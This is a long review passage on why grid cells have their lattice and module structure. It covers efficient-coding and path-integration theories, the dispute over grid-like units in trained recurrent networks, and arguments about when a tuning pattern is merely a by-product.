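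Two other predictions of the theory roughly agree with the data. The first is that an animal would need about ten modules to locate itself to within 10 centimetres in a 10-metre square. Researchers have found four or five while sampling up to half of the relevant length of the entorhinal cortex, but the required range and precision are guesses. The second is that, with the simple decoder, lattice spacing should be about 1.65 times field width. The measured ratio was 1.63 in normal mice and 1.66 in mice without the HCN1 ion channel, whose grids are larger. This is a better test than the ratio between modules because the measured value barely changed when the scale did, although the predicted value depends on details of the decoder.

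The theory's predictions have been less accurate in three dimensions. Wei and colleagues predicted that grid fields in a volume would be arranged like spheres in one of the two densest regular packings. In later recordings, the fields did not form such a regular lattice.

### Why shifted copies are an inefficient code

All these calculations assume modules of shifted copies and optimize their arrangement. They do not show that an efficient code should have such modules, as Mathis and colleagues acknowledged in 2012. If different fields in a module were moved by different amounts, the lattice would disappear but the resolution would stay the same. Cells would not need to share a spacing either, as long as the population included every scale.

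Dorrell and Whittington go further and argue that shifted copies make the code worse. A grid cell responds identically at positions one lattice spacing apart. A cell with a different lattice could tell those positions apart, but a shifted copy also responds identically at them, so the module as a whole can't distinguish them.

This example has three cells, A, B and C, and a track with six positions. In the code with shifted copies, each cell fires at every third position. In the irregular code, each cell fires at three irregularly spaced positions.

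| Position | Active cells, shifted copies | Active cells, irregular fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B | B |
| 3 | C | C |
| 4 | A | A and B |
| 5 | B | B and C |
| 6 | C | A and C |

The irregular cells fire somewhat more than the shifted copies, but they distinguish all six positions instead of only three. Adding more shifted copies with the same spacing would not distinguish position 1 from position 4. In general, N cells that are either on or off have up to 2ᴺ combinations, and a module uses very few of them. Herz (2016) described the same puzzle in a conference talk, noting that a single module cannot represent location but could if its cells differed in scale or orientation.

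Some models produce hexagonal lattices from coding objectives alone. One kind requires the difference in activity between nearby positions to be proportional to the distance between them, while limiting total firing. But the lattices in these models fall into two groups with orientations about 30° apart, so the cells are not all shifted copies of one another. Recordings do not show this split. When modellers add path integration, the lattices line up. For this reason, Dorrell and Whittington regard shifted copies as better evidence than hexagons of what grid cells are for.

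### Why shifted copies make path integration easy

To path-integrate, the brain has to update the pattern of activity correctly each time the animal moves. With the shifted copies in the example, three rules are enough for a step to the right: A activates B, B activates C, and C activates A. These rules work at every position, so the update does not depend on which of a cell's fields the animal is in.

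The irregular code has no such rules. If B is active, the next pattern could be C alone, B and C, or A and C, depending on which other cells are active. The brain would need a separate rule for each combination and would have to learn new rules for every new stretch of track. A place code with one field per cell would be as easy to update as the shifted copies, but it would need a cell for every position.

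Using several modules lets a few cells represent many positions while keeping updates simple. Adding a second module of four cells, each firing at every fourth position, gives 12 different combinations from seven cells. A third module of five cells raises this to 60 combinations from 12 cells. Each module updates separately, so a step to the right takes 12 rules, compared with 60 if every combination needed its own.

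Conjunctive cells could carry out the updates. In the standard circuit model, grid cell A excites a conjunctive cell that has the same lattice but fires only during rightward movement. That cell excites grid cell B, whose lattice is shifted to the right. Other conjunctive cells do the same for other directions. Dorrell and Whittington note that estimates of real connections from spike timing match this shifted pattern. This is some of the best evidence for their view, because the model predicted the wiring before anyone had measured it.

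In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) assume that movements across a surface can be added in any order and that firing rates are limited, so activity cannot keep changing in new ways for ever. They derive that the possible states of the population form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which travelling far enough in either of two directions leads back to the start. A module of shifted copies has this structure, and recordings of whole modules show it too.

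But the torus does not determine the shape of each cell's fields. Xu and colleagues built a network whose activity had to lie on a torus and found hexagonal fields only when the torus was of intermediate size. The fields were diffuse on a small torus and almost square on a large one. Path integration therefore explains shifted copies well, but something more is needed to explain hexagons, and efficient packing is a reasonable candidate.

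### Which code is best for which task

Dorrell and Whittington tested these ideas by computing the best code under different assumptions. As in similarity matching, they required responses to be non-negative and fixed the total activity at each position. They then varied whether the code had to support path integration and whether the measure of coding quality was linear or nonlinear. With more cells than positions, single-field place cells were best in every case. With few cells, the results were as follows.

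| Measure of quality | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with single fields | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

A linear decoder adds up the cells' responses with fixed weights. It can respond to one position alone if a cell fires only there, but it cannot respond only to a combination of cells. In the irregular code above, A and B are both active at position 4. Their sum is 2 there and 1 at positions 1, 2, 5 and 6, and no other choice of weights gives a signal at position 4 alone. A decoder needs a nonlinear step, such as a threshold, to respond only when both cells fire.

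The linear measure in the table is the similarity-matching objective. It favours single fields when path integration is not required, because it keeps rewarding a code for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart, so combinations add little to the score.

Dorrell and Whittington's nonlinear measure does not reward differences between two patterns beyond a set amount. The code can then improve only by separating positions that are still easy to confuse, which combinations of active cells do well. Without path integration, the best cells have several irregular fields, much like those that Eliav and colleagues recorded in bats.

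For path integration, the researchers required each movement to have a single matrix of connection strengths, W, that updates the activity correctly from every position:

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x).

In the example with shifted copies, the matrix for a step to the right passes activity from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. The irregular code cannot meet this condition. Its first three steps determine the whole matrix, and that matrix would make all three cells active at position 6, when only A and C should be.

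A code that satisfies the equation must consist of a few regular waves across space. These add up to a repeating pattern, whereas an isolated place field requires many waves, more than a small population can support. The linear measure then favours one grid module, while the nonlinear measure favours several because it gives higher scores to combinations that resolve the ambiguities within each module.

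By this account, grid cells are the most efficient code for path integration, but not for position alone. Earlier studies' claims that grid cells outperform place cells remain true, because those studies compared them only with place cells that had one or a few fields. Given that the modules exist, efficiency can also explain some of their details. For example, it predicts small rotations between neighbouring modules, which agrees with measurements.

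The result depends heavily on how strictly the model defines path integration. Requiring a given step to change the activity by the same matrix everywhere is already close to requiring cells to have shifted copies of the same firing pattern. An animal could in principle path-integrate with irregular fields by learning a separate rule for every combination of position and step. The case for grid cells therefore also depends on the brain benefiting from a simple rule that carries over to new places, which is plausible but which the calculation does not test.

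### Reservations and open puzzles

The journal eLife published the review in July 2026 with an editorial assessment and comments from three reviewers. The editors called the framework potentially interesting, but judged the empirical support for path integration "not yet as definitive as the manuscript's framing sometimes suggests". All three reviewers likewise said that disrupting grid cells impairs path integration, but that path integration is hard to isolate in rodent experiments and the results have other possible interpretations. In their reply, Dorrell and Whittington agreed that they had overstated this evidence and promised to revise the text. They still think the experiments, circuit models and optimal codes together point to path integration.

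One reviewer noted that researchers still debate whether grid cells perform path integration or only reflect its result. If another part of the brain did the updating, shifted copies would be harder to explain, because cells that only receive an updated position would not require a simple updating rule. The matching connections between grid cells and conjunctive cells are evidence against this possibility but do not rule it out.

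Another reviewer questioned whether cells in a module are exact copies. A grid cell fires more strongly in some of its fields than in others, and cells in the same module differ slightly in spacing and orientation. These differences could help distinguish positions that a module of exact copies would confuse, which would give efficient coding a larger role. Dorrell and Whittington replied that some networks trained to path-integrate show a similar spread of orientations, so this variation is compatible with their theory. They acknowledged that the differences in firing between fields have no obvious role so far.

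The same reviewer suggested that several modules might exist for a reason other than efficient coding. *Network mechanisms of grid cells* gives a partial alternative. In a circuit that path-integrates, activity has to move across the network at a rate that matches the animal's running speed, which probably requires all the cells to share one spacing and orientation. A brain with several spacings would then need a separate network for each. This could explain why spacings fall into distinct groups instead of varying smoothly, but not why the brain needs more than one spacing.

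No model yet derives all four facts from the code's purpose. The models that produce several modules build the effect of movement into the connection matrix, so they contain no conjunctive cells. More conventional trained networks represent movement explicitly, but they seem to path-integrate differently from the brain.

Real grids are also less regular than the theory assumes. *On local metrics, subjective spaces, and black holes* (Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues, 2023) argues that a regular lattice covering all of space fits recordings from empty boxes but not those from more natural settings. For example, lattices bend along the walls of trapezoidal enclosures and shift in response to rewards. Animals can still path-integrate to some extent in large or three-dimensional spaces, where the lattice is weaker, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that links path integration to the lattice.

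Dorrell and Whittington suggest that the underlying code may still be regular. If walls and other landmarks correct an animal's estimate of its position, the estimate will be offset by different amounts in different places, and a map of a grid cell's firing will look distorted even if the module is working normally. For the irregular fields seen in three dimensions, they cite recent evidence that the fields can be understood as a sequence of two-dimensional projections. Recordings of many cells at once could test the explanation for distorted lattices. A correction should move the firing fields of every cell in a module by the same amount, so two cells from the same module should keep the same shift relative to each other even where both lattices bend.

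## Do networks trained to navigate show what grid cells are for?

If modules of shifted lattices are the best code for path integration, an artificial network trained to path-integrate might learn them without having them built in. Two teams reported grid-like units in such networks in 2018. Later work showed that the lattices depended less on path integration than on the form of output the researchers trained the networks to produce.

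Most of the networks in this dispute are recurrent, meaning that each unit's activity depends partly on the other units' activity a moment earlier. This lets the network keep and update an estimate of position.

### The first grid-like units

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network of 100 recurrent units. At each step the network received a simulated animal's speed and direction, and its two outputs had to give the animal's x and y coordinates. Training minimised the squared error plus two penalties, one on large input and output weights and one on squared activity, which represents the energy neurons use to fire. They also added noise to the units and set the speed to zero for much of the time, so the network had to hold its position estimate despite the noise.

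After training, some units fired at the points of a regular lattice. Others fired along a wall, in parallel bands or in irregular patches. Physiologists have reported all of these patterns in the entorhinal cortex. The wall-related units appeared before the grid-like ones, roughly as in young rats.

But the grid-like units did not appear without the noise or the penalty on activity. The shape of their lattices depended on the shape of the arena. They were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas rats have hexagonal grids even in square boxes. The network also had no range of lattice spacings. Cueva and Wei wondered whether rats raised in a single square enclosure would develop square grids.

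Andrea Banino and colleagues used a more elaborate network in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018). A recurrent network received velocity signals and fed a layer of units that were not connected to one another. That layer drove the outputs, which had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. During training, a procedure called dropout silenced half of the layer's units at random. Some units in the layer developed patterns resembling hexagonal grids, and Banino and colleagues wrote that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of grid cells, found it "striking" that a model with such different origins had produced the biological pattern, according to The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the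 Brain*.

### How the target shapes the lattice

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed a mathematical explanation for these patterns in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019). They developed it further, and criticised the earlier networks, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023).

Part of the criticism used the grid score, a standard measure of how hexagonal a firing map is. Researchers correlate the map with shifted copies of itself, then rotate the resulting pattern and correlate it with the unrotated version. A hexagonal lattice matches itself after a turn of 60° or 120° but not after 30°, 90° or 150°, and the score is the smallest gap between these two sets of correlations. The units in Banino's network scored no higher than smoothed random noise. The network also failed outside its training arena, where the units' activity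 usually stopped changing once the simulated animal walked past where a wall had been removed.

The theory begins with the target, the activity that the network must produce. Let pᵢ(x) be the target activity of simulated place cell i at position x, and g(x) the activity of one unit inside the network. If the output weights are as good as possible, the unit reduces the error most by maximising

∬ g(x) Σ(x, x′) g(x′) dx dx′, with ∫ g(x)² dx = 1.

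Here Σ(x, x′) is the average of pᵢ(x)pᵢ(x′) over all place cells, so it measures how similar the target is at two positions. If identical place fields cover the room evenly, this similarity depends only on the displacement between the positions. The best map then consists of regular stripes of high and low activity. The value of each stripe spacing equals its power in a single place cell's tuning curve, so the shape of the place fields determines which spacing is best.

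The table compares two shapes. One is a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 12 cm. The other is the same bump minus one twice as wide, scaled so that the centre and surround sum to zero.

| Stripe spacing | Power, simple bump | Power, centre and surround |
|---|---|---|
| No stripes (uniform activity) | 1 | 0 |
| 220 cm | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 110 cm | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 78 cm | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 55 cm | 0.15 | 0.13 |
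| 40 cm | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With simple bumps, uniform activity has the most power, so there is no reason for a lattice to form. The surround removes the uniform component, which leaves the most power at a spacing of about 78 cm. A surround in the eye likewise makes ganglion cells respond best to intermediate spatial frequencies.

This fixes the spacing of the stripes but not their direction, and any mixture of directions is equally good. Requiring activity to be nonnegative makes one mixture better than the others. Two sets of stripes at right angles add up to a square lattice whose troughs are as deep as its peaks are high, and its lowest point is 2 standard deviations below the average. Three sets at 60° to one another give a hexagonal lattice with tall peaks and shallow troughs, and its lowest point is only 1.2 standard deviations below. The hexagonal pattern therefore needs the least negative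 activity for the same overall strength. Sorscher and colleagues proved that a weak penalty on negative activity favours this pattern.

The theory also predicts square lattices when the target fields are wide compared with the room, because only a few broad stripes fit, and most of them run parallel to the walls. Sorscher and colleagues tested the predictions in three kinds of network. All three learned square patterns when the target fields were broad. With surrounds, they learned irregular patterns, or hexagonal ones if activity or connections also had to be nonnegative.

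One of the three, based on a 2016 model by Yedidyah Dordek and colleagues, learned hexagonal lattices even though it received no velocity signal and could not path-integrate. Sorscher and colleagues accept that the existence of grid cells therefore does not by itself imply path integration. They claim the converse, that training a network to path-integrate under simple biological constraints produces grid cells.

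### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested that claim in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks on path integration in a simulated box 2.2 metres square. They varied the type of recurrent network, the units' response function, the training algorithm, the form of the target and the random starting values, or seed. They concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, rather than sampling all combinations evenly.

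A network passed the path integration test if its average error was below 10 cm. The test for grid cells was deliberately lenient. A network "possibly" had them if even one unit's grid score exceeded a threshold, set at 0.8 in the main comparison. A unit with a single triangular blob is not a grid cell but can score high enough to count as one, so this rule gives an upper limit on how many networks had grid cells.

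Most networks learned to path-integrate, but few had even one possible grid unit. The form of the target made the difference.

| What the network had to output | Did lattices appear? |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | No |
| Polar coordinates | No |
| Place cells with simple Gaussian bumps | No |
| Difference of two Gaussians of equal height | No |
| Difference of two Gaussians, heights within the range the theory favours | Rarely |
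| Difference of softmaxes | Yes, at suitable field widths |
| Difference of softmaxes, with several fields of varied size per cell | No |

A softmax rescales the simulated place cells' activity so that it adds up to 1 at every position, so subtracting a wide softmax from a narrow one gives each cell a surround that balances its centre. Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers by Sorscher, Aran Nayebi and their co-authors described a difference of Gaussians of equal height, while the accompanying code used softmaxes. With equal heights, a surround twice as wide as the centre covers four times the area, so it outweighs the centre and uniform activity again has the most power. The methods section of the 2023 paper does describe the softmax version.

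The researchers then looked closely at the range of heights where the theory predicts lattices. Of 1,086 runs, one had better grid scores than the softmax networks, and two more runs with the same settings but different seeds scored poorly. This was a demanding comparison, since a run could contain some grid-like units and still score below the softmax networks. But most runs in that range scored about the same as smoothed noise or worse, so the right power spectrum was not enough.

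When grids did appear, they almost always formed a single module, and wider target fields gave wider grid spacing. Such a network therefore cannot predict the spacing of an animal's grids, because the modeller sets the spacing by choosing the field width. It also cannot predict the ratio of spacings between modules. Schaeffer and colleagues treated networks with different target widths as if they were separate modules, and obtained ratios closer to 1 than the roughly 1.4 measured in rats.

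The last row of the table weakens the biological interpretation the most. Real place cells can have several fields of different sizes, as Eliav and colleagues found in bats. When the targets had fields like these, the networks located the animal as accurately as before but learned no grids.

The sweep is weaker evidence against Cueva and Wei's network. Schaeffer and colleagues list dropout and weight penalties among the settings they varied, but not the injected noise and activity penalty that Cueva and Wei found essential. However, that network's lattices were rectangular in the square arena, so it did not explain the hexagonal pattern.

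### The reply and the rejoinder

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied that the sweep confirmed their theory, because hexagonal grids appeared "precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and were absent when it predicted none. On this view, networks with coordinate or simple Gaussian targets should not count as failures. Their 2023 paper states on its first page that surrounds and nonnegative activity are both essential. But its highlights mention only path integration and nonnegative firing and leave out surrounds, the kind of omission Schaeffer and colleagues objected to.

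Sorscher and colleagues also had evidence that their networks resemble the brain in other respects. The networks' stable activity patterns formed a torus, like the activity recorded from grid modules. The researchers had not built in the torus, and they could find the circuit's organisation only by analysing all the units together. They also used the units' firing maps to predict the maps of 778 entorhinal neurons recorded in rats. The predictions were nearly as good as those made from other recorded neurons, and much better than those made from a hand-built set of perfect grids.

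That comparison provides little evidence about grid cells, though. Randomly generated maps with the same average and spatial correlations as the recordings predicted the neurons about as well, and Banino's network did too, despite its poor grids. Most of the advantage over the hand-built model came from units with irregular firing, which is also common in the entorhinal cortex.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested a general reason why such comparisons could mislead. Linear regression predicts a neuron's activity by combining the activity of a network's units, so a network with more varied activity gives the regression more patterns to combine. They estimated each network's effective number of dimensions as (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components of its activity. Two equal variances give 2 dimensions, while a 90:10 split gives about 1.2. Networks with more dimensions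 had scored higher in an earlier comparison with mouse recordings. Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence, but other groups found a similar one in studies of monkey vision and human hearing.

The dispute continued in Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They argued that the "unified theory" describes the targets and leaves out both path integration and the way recurrent networks learn. They also tested several of its specific claims:

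- **Simple Gaussian targets.** Sorscher and colleagues had released code that produced square lattices from these targets. It used an architecture similar to Banino's, with 50 per cent dropout. Reducing the dropout, lowering the learning rate or changing the training algorithm removed the lattices without making path integration worse.
- **Nonnegative activity.** The theory predicts that this constraint favours hexagonal lattices over square ones. In the trained networks it raised hexagonal scores but raised square scores even more, and both kinds of lattice appeared in the same network.
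- **Field width.** The reply had reported stable results for target widths of 11 to 13 cm. Over a range of 8 to 20 cm, grids often disappeared, even in networks as large as those of Sorscher and colleagues.

Sensitivity to settings is the less serious objection because, as Dorrell and Whittington point out, the brain could use the settings that work. The target's surround is harder to defend. It creates the preferred spacing, but Gaussian curves fit real place cells better than centre-surround ones. The theory would become much more plausible if physiologists found a centre-surround signal among the inputs or outputs of grid cells. Sorscher and colleagues note that any stable spatial signals with the same correlations would work, so the signal need not come from place cells.

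The lattices in these networks come from the training target, but training on path integration gives them a common orientation, which helps to turn them into a module.

### Path integration without the grid units

A network may have grid cells and path-integrate without using the grid cells to do so. Sorscher and colleagues tested for this by ablation, setting units' activity to zero at every step. Removing the units with the highest grid scores made the network's position estimates much worse, while removing those with the lowest scores made little difference. They concluded that grid cells form the core of the path integrator and that irregular units help convert its signal into place cell activity.

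Later researchers reached a different conclusion. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the teams of Vemund Schøyen and Markus Pettersen found that these networks also contain band-like units, which fire in parallel stripes across the room. These units seem to perform the path integration, and the networks can still path-integrate without their grid units.

Chu and colleagues (2025) explained how the network produces hexagonal grids. It splits two-dimensional movement into movement along two directions. For each direction, a group of units forms a ring, and a bump of activity travels round the ring as the animal moves. Each unit fires at regular intervals along that direction, whatever the animal's position in the other, so its firing map consists of bands. The network then combines the bands into hexagonal grids because the training target rewards them.

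It is not clear why the first ablation experiment came out differently. One possible explanation is how Sorscher and colleagues measured the damage. They kept the output weights fixed and took the position of the most active output cell as the network's estimate. Removing grid units could make this estimate wrong even if the remaining units still encoded the animal's position correctly. Training a new readout on the remaining units would show whether they did.

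If the band-like units do the tracking, these networks are a poor guide to the brain's mechanism, which seems to rely on conjunctive cells. Nobody has yet reported a trained network that relies on such cells. Cueva and Wei also found that their network's connections did not resemble those of the standard circuit model.

### What it took to get several modules

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2022 that path integration is too weak a requirement to produce grids, and that the missing ingredients were properties of a good code, such as a very large range and resistance to errors. The following year they trained a network on this basis, with no place cells or coordinates as targets. It developed several modules, each with aligned lattices. Dorrell and Whittington list what the researchers had added:

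- a separate matrix of recurrent weights for each movement, in place of a velocity input;
- nonnegative activity with a fixed overall strength at every position;
- a penalty that pushes the activity patterns for different positions apart;
- a requirement that nearby positions differ in activity in proportion to the distance between them;
- a penalty that limits how much of the available range of activity the code uses.

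The third item seems to be why several modules are worthwhile. It uses the nonlinear measure from Dorrell and Whittington's own calculations, in which each pair of positions adds a penalty proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the difference between their activity patterns. With σ = 1, increasing d from 0 to 1 reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.61, but increasing it from 3 to 4 reduces it by only about 0.01. Adding a second module therefore reduces the total penalty a lot, because it separates positions that have similar activity patterns in the first. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules of shifted copies emerge as the best solution, and both use this measure. Some other models have several modules only because their designers divided the units into modules beforehand.

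This is better evidence about function than the earlier networks provided, because none of the added terms contains a preferred lattice. But the researchers chose the terms with the known properties of grid cells in mind, and five conditions leave a lot of room for adjustment. The requirement about nearby positions has an especially strong effect. In 2022 Dehong Xu and colleagues found that networks with simple Gaussian targets learned lattices only when training included a similar requirement.

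### Reporting how often a pattern appears

A trained network that resembles the brain supports a claim about the brain's objective only if other objectives would not have given the same result. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that different objectives can have the same solution, as the model without velocity signals shows. They also note that a single objective can have many solutions, since thousands of networks learned path integration without developing grids. Researchers can't detect either problem from one successful network, so they should also report how often the pattern appears across the choices they could reasonably have made.

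The result depends on which choices are counted. A low rate across all 11,000 networks does not refute a theory that predicts grids only for certain targets, and it is not the probability that a brain would develop them. Separate rates for settings where the theory predicts grids and settings where it does not, both compared with smoothed noise, would be more informative. Each setting also needs enough seeds, because one success in three runs, the best case from the favoured range, is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 91 per cent. The place-like units in Wang and colleagues' sensory-prediction network are better supported in this respect, since they appeared under nearly all settings.

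Researchers can also check whether each design choice that produces the pattern improves performance on the task. The softmax target did not make path integration more accurate, and neither did heavy dropout in the network that learned square lattices. When a choice determines whether grids appear but leaves accuracy unchanged, the need for accurate path integration cannot explain the grids.

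## When is a tuning pattern a by-product?

A lattice that appears in a network without improving the network's accuracy could be a by-product of how researchers trained the network. Tuning patterns in neurons may be by-products too, and biologists have argued since the 1970s about how to recognise by-products.

### The spandrels argument

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) begins with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Two arches that meet at a right angle leave a tapering triangular space between them, called a spandrel. Mosaicists decorated each of the four spandrels with an evangelist and, below him, a man pouring water from a pitcher. The spandrels are a by-product of mounting a dome on rounded arches, but the designs fit them so neatly that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces to hold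 the mosaics.

Gould and Lewontin thought that evolutionary biologists often made the visitor's mistake. They divided an animal into traits, proposed a use for each one and accepted the proposal if it sounded plausible. If it failed, they looked for another use. In one of Gould and Lewontin's examples, a researcher named Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked the model and, to a lesser extent, their mates, but became less aggressive each time. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals mainly while a rival could still father the chicks. But the males could have just learned that the model was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing the model to other males only after the eggs were laid, but did not.

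The paper lists several other reasons why a trait might exist. It can spread by chance. It can accompany another trait that selection favoured, as the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* probably accompanied its larger head and hind limbs. It can suit the environment without selection for that fit, as when corals with identical genes grow into different shapes in different currents. Animals can also put an existing structure to a new use, in which case its present usefulness doesn't explain why it exists.

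Defenders of optimality models reply that the models do not assume animals are perfect. John Maynard Smith set out this position in 1978, a year before the spandrels paper. A modeller states what an animal can do, what it gains and what limits it, then derives the best solution. If the prediction fails, at least one of those statements is wrong. The prediction therefore tests the stated goals and limits, not whether nature always finds the optimum. This defence works well for a model that could have failed, but poorly for a modeller who changes the limits after every failure and never considers that the trait might have no use. Gould's target was narrower than many readers assumed. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, he describes the spandrels paper as a critique of the idea that selection explains everything about the form of organisms, not of natural selection itself.

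Laughlin's fly cell is a good example for the defenders, because he could not adjust the predicted curve once he had measured the contrasts. Edge detectors in V1 are a harder case. They may save energy, but a cortex with a Hebbian learning rule could also adapt to its surroundings as the corals do, developing edge detectors without selection for them in particular.

Chance matters most for traits that make little difference to reproduction. Gould and Lewontin explain that selection reliably outweighs chance only when Ns is well above 1, where N is the population size and s is the proportional reproductive advantage. Suppose that changing the ratio between grid modules from 1.4 to 1.65, which saves about 7 per cent of the cells, raised a rat's reproductive success by one part in 100,000. In a population of 10,000, Ns would be 0.1, and chance would largely determine which ratio became common.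 Even a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance (2s) of spreading through the population.

### What drives a unit and what the unit drives

In 1988 Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski showed that a familiar tuning pattern can be misleading. They trained a small network to work out the curvature of a surface from its shading. The network had 122 input units that imitated ON and OFF cells in the eye, 27 hidden units, and 24 output units that had to signal the amount and direction of curvature. The training images showed smoothly shaded surfaces, with no edges to detect. When Lehky and Sejnowski tested the hidden units with bars of light, as a physiologist would, many responded much like the simple cells of V1.

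A physiologist who recorded only from these units would probably call them edge or bar detectors. To find out what they contributed, Lehky and Sejnowski examined each unit's projective field, meaning its connections to the output units. Some hidden units helped the outputs signal the direction of curvature, while others helped them distinguish bulges from hollows. Two units with identical receptive fields respond to the same inputs, but they can have different functions if they send their signals to different places.

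In this network, the response to edges was a by-product, but the units were essential to the task. The experiment shows that edge-like receptive fields are compatible with more than one function, and that mapping them more carefully would not reveal which function a cell has. To find that out, physiologists also need to know which cells receive its signals and how those cells respond. The experiment does not show that V1 computes curvature.

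### Columns that some monkeys lack

The arrangement of cells can be a by-product even if the cells' tuning is useful. In many parts of the cortex, cells stacked above one another share a tuning property and form a column. In a macaque's V1, for example, stripes of cells that respond mainly to the left eye alternate with stripes that respond mainly to the right. Many neuroscientists regarded columns as basic units of cortical processing. In 2005 Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued in *The cortical column: a structure without a function* that nobody had shown what columns are for.

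Some of their best evidence came from squirrel monkeys. Some have clear eye stripes, others have almost none, and others have them in only part of V1, yet researchers had found no matching differences in vision. Comparisons between species also suggest that columns are unnecessary. Cats and macaques have columns of cells that prefer the same edge angle, while rats and mice have cells tuned to edge angle that aren't arranged in orderly columns.

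Stripes can even develop where selection could not have favoured them. In 1978 Martha Constantine-Paton and Margaret Law reported implanting a third eye in frog embryos. Each side of a frog's visual midbrain normally receives most of its input from one eye and has no stripes. When fibres from the extra eye grew into the same area as fibres from a normal eye, the two sets separated into alternating stripes. Frogs did not evolve with three eyes, so the stripes must come from a more general process of development.

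Columns may help by shortening the brain's wiring. Cells with similar tuning often connect to one another, so placing them together saves space and energy. Tests of eyesight would not detect this benefit, so normal vision in monkeys without stripes does not rule it out. But if the saving matters, it is puzzling that healthy monkeys of the same species differ so much in their stripes.

### Place-like units in networks that recognise objects

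Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for spatial tuning in networks with no spatial task. They built a virtual laboratory and took 24 views, 15° apart, from each of 289 positions in a square area. They fed the images to networks trained to recognise objects in photographs and to versions with random weights. Two of the designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. A third, the vision transformer, has fewer built-in assumptions about which parts of an image belong together.

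Luo and colleagues classified units by criteria from neuroscience. A place unit needed a field covering at least 10 pixels of its activity map and at most half of the environment. A border unit had to score above 0.5 on a measure comparing its activity near a wall with its activity in the centre. Many units qualified as place, border or head-direction cells, and most had mixed tuning. Such units also appeared in untrained networks.

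The researchers then used weighted sums of the units' activity to estimate the viewer's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall. They fitted the weights on views from some positions and tested them on others. When they used 30 per cent of the positions for fitting, every network, trained or untrained, did much better than chance. They then removed the units with the strongest spatial tuning and fitted the weights again. The errors barely changed even when they removed a large proportion of the units, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights did more damage, but much of the information remained.

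Some spatial tuning is almost unavoidable in such networks because nearby positions have similar views. If a unit's response changes smoothly with the image, it usually changes smoothly with position too, and a smooth map may well have one or two regions of high activity. The position estimates remain accurate when units are removed because many units carry overlapping information. For example, if a thousand noiseless units each respond to a different mixture of the two coordinates, any two of them are enough to determine the position.

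The experiment therefore shows that a population can contain information about place without place-like units. It cannot show whether an animal uses its place cells, because fitting new weights after each removal tests what information the remaining units contain, and an animal's neurons may depend on their existing connections. The networks also did not need to compute their location, because the researchers supplied the decoder. The ablation of grid-like units in navigation networks had the opposite problem, because the readout stayed fixed.

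The reviewers of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* pointed out several differences between these units and real cells. Experiments suggest that spatial cells keep firing in the dark, when a purely visual network would have nothing to respond to. If a prominent landmark moves, the preferred directions of an animal's head-direction cells rotate together, including those facing away from the landmark. Most of the networks' tuned units depended on heading, and the few place units that did not were weakly tuned. The analysis also left out grid cells. One reviewer concluded that the work provided a null hypothesis but had not shown that real cells fit it.

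Luo and colleagues replied that they had intended to provide a null hypothesis, and that researchers should rule out such simple explanations before claiming a special role for a type of cell. They planned to blur the images to match rodent vision and to vary the rooms. The journal's editors called the findings important but the direct evidence incomplete, which seems right. The study is a good reason to distrust a cell's label as evidence of its function, but it does not outweigh experiments in which changing the activity of place cells changes behaviour.

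Regular lattices are harder to obtain by accident. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) used the t-SNE algorithm to place images of handwritten digits and objects at points on a plane, then trained networks to output the activity of 256 simulated place cells for each image's point. They described the task as non-spatial, but its training targets encoded positions on a plane. They reported grid-like activity, although the units fired in scattered spots and did not form typical hexagonal grids.

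Li and colleagues' navigation networks are more informative about by-products. With a low learning rate and strict limits on the size of each update, some units developed hexagonal patterns. With a higher learning rate, four-sided patterns began to appear. When the simulated place cells covered only part of the room, the network still learned its task well but developed no clear lattice.

### How discrete grid modules could develop

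Development may explain some features of grid cells even if the lattice itself is useful. Several properties of cells change gradually along the entorhinal cortex, but the lattice spacing jumps from one module to the next. Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025), in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, show how gradual changes could produce these jumps.

Khona and colleagues started with a standard circuit model in which nearby cells compete and activity settles into evenly spaced bumps across a sheet of cells. Broader connections give wider spacing between the bumps. When the researchers gradually changed the breadth of the connections from one end of the sheet to the other, the spacing also changed gradually, and the sheet did not divide into modules, which are regions that each have their own spacing. They then added a second set of connections, slightly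 broader than the first and equally broad everywhere. This time the sheet divided into a few modules, even though no property of the cells or connections changed abruptly at the boundaries.

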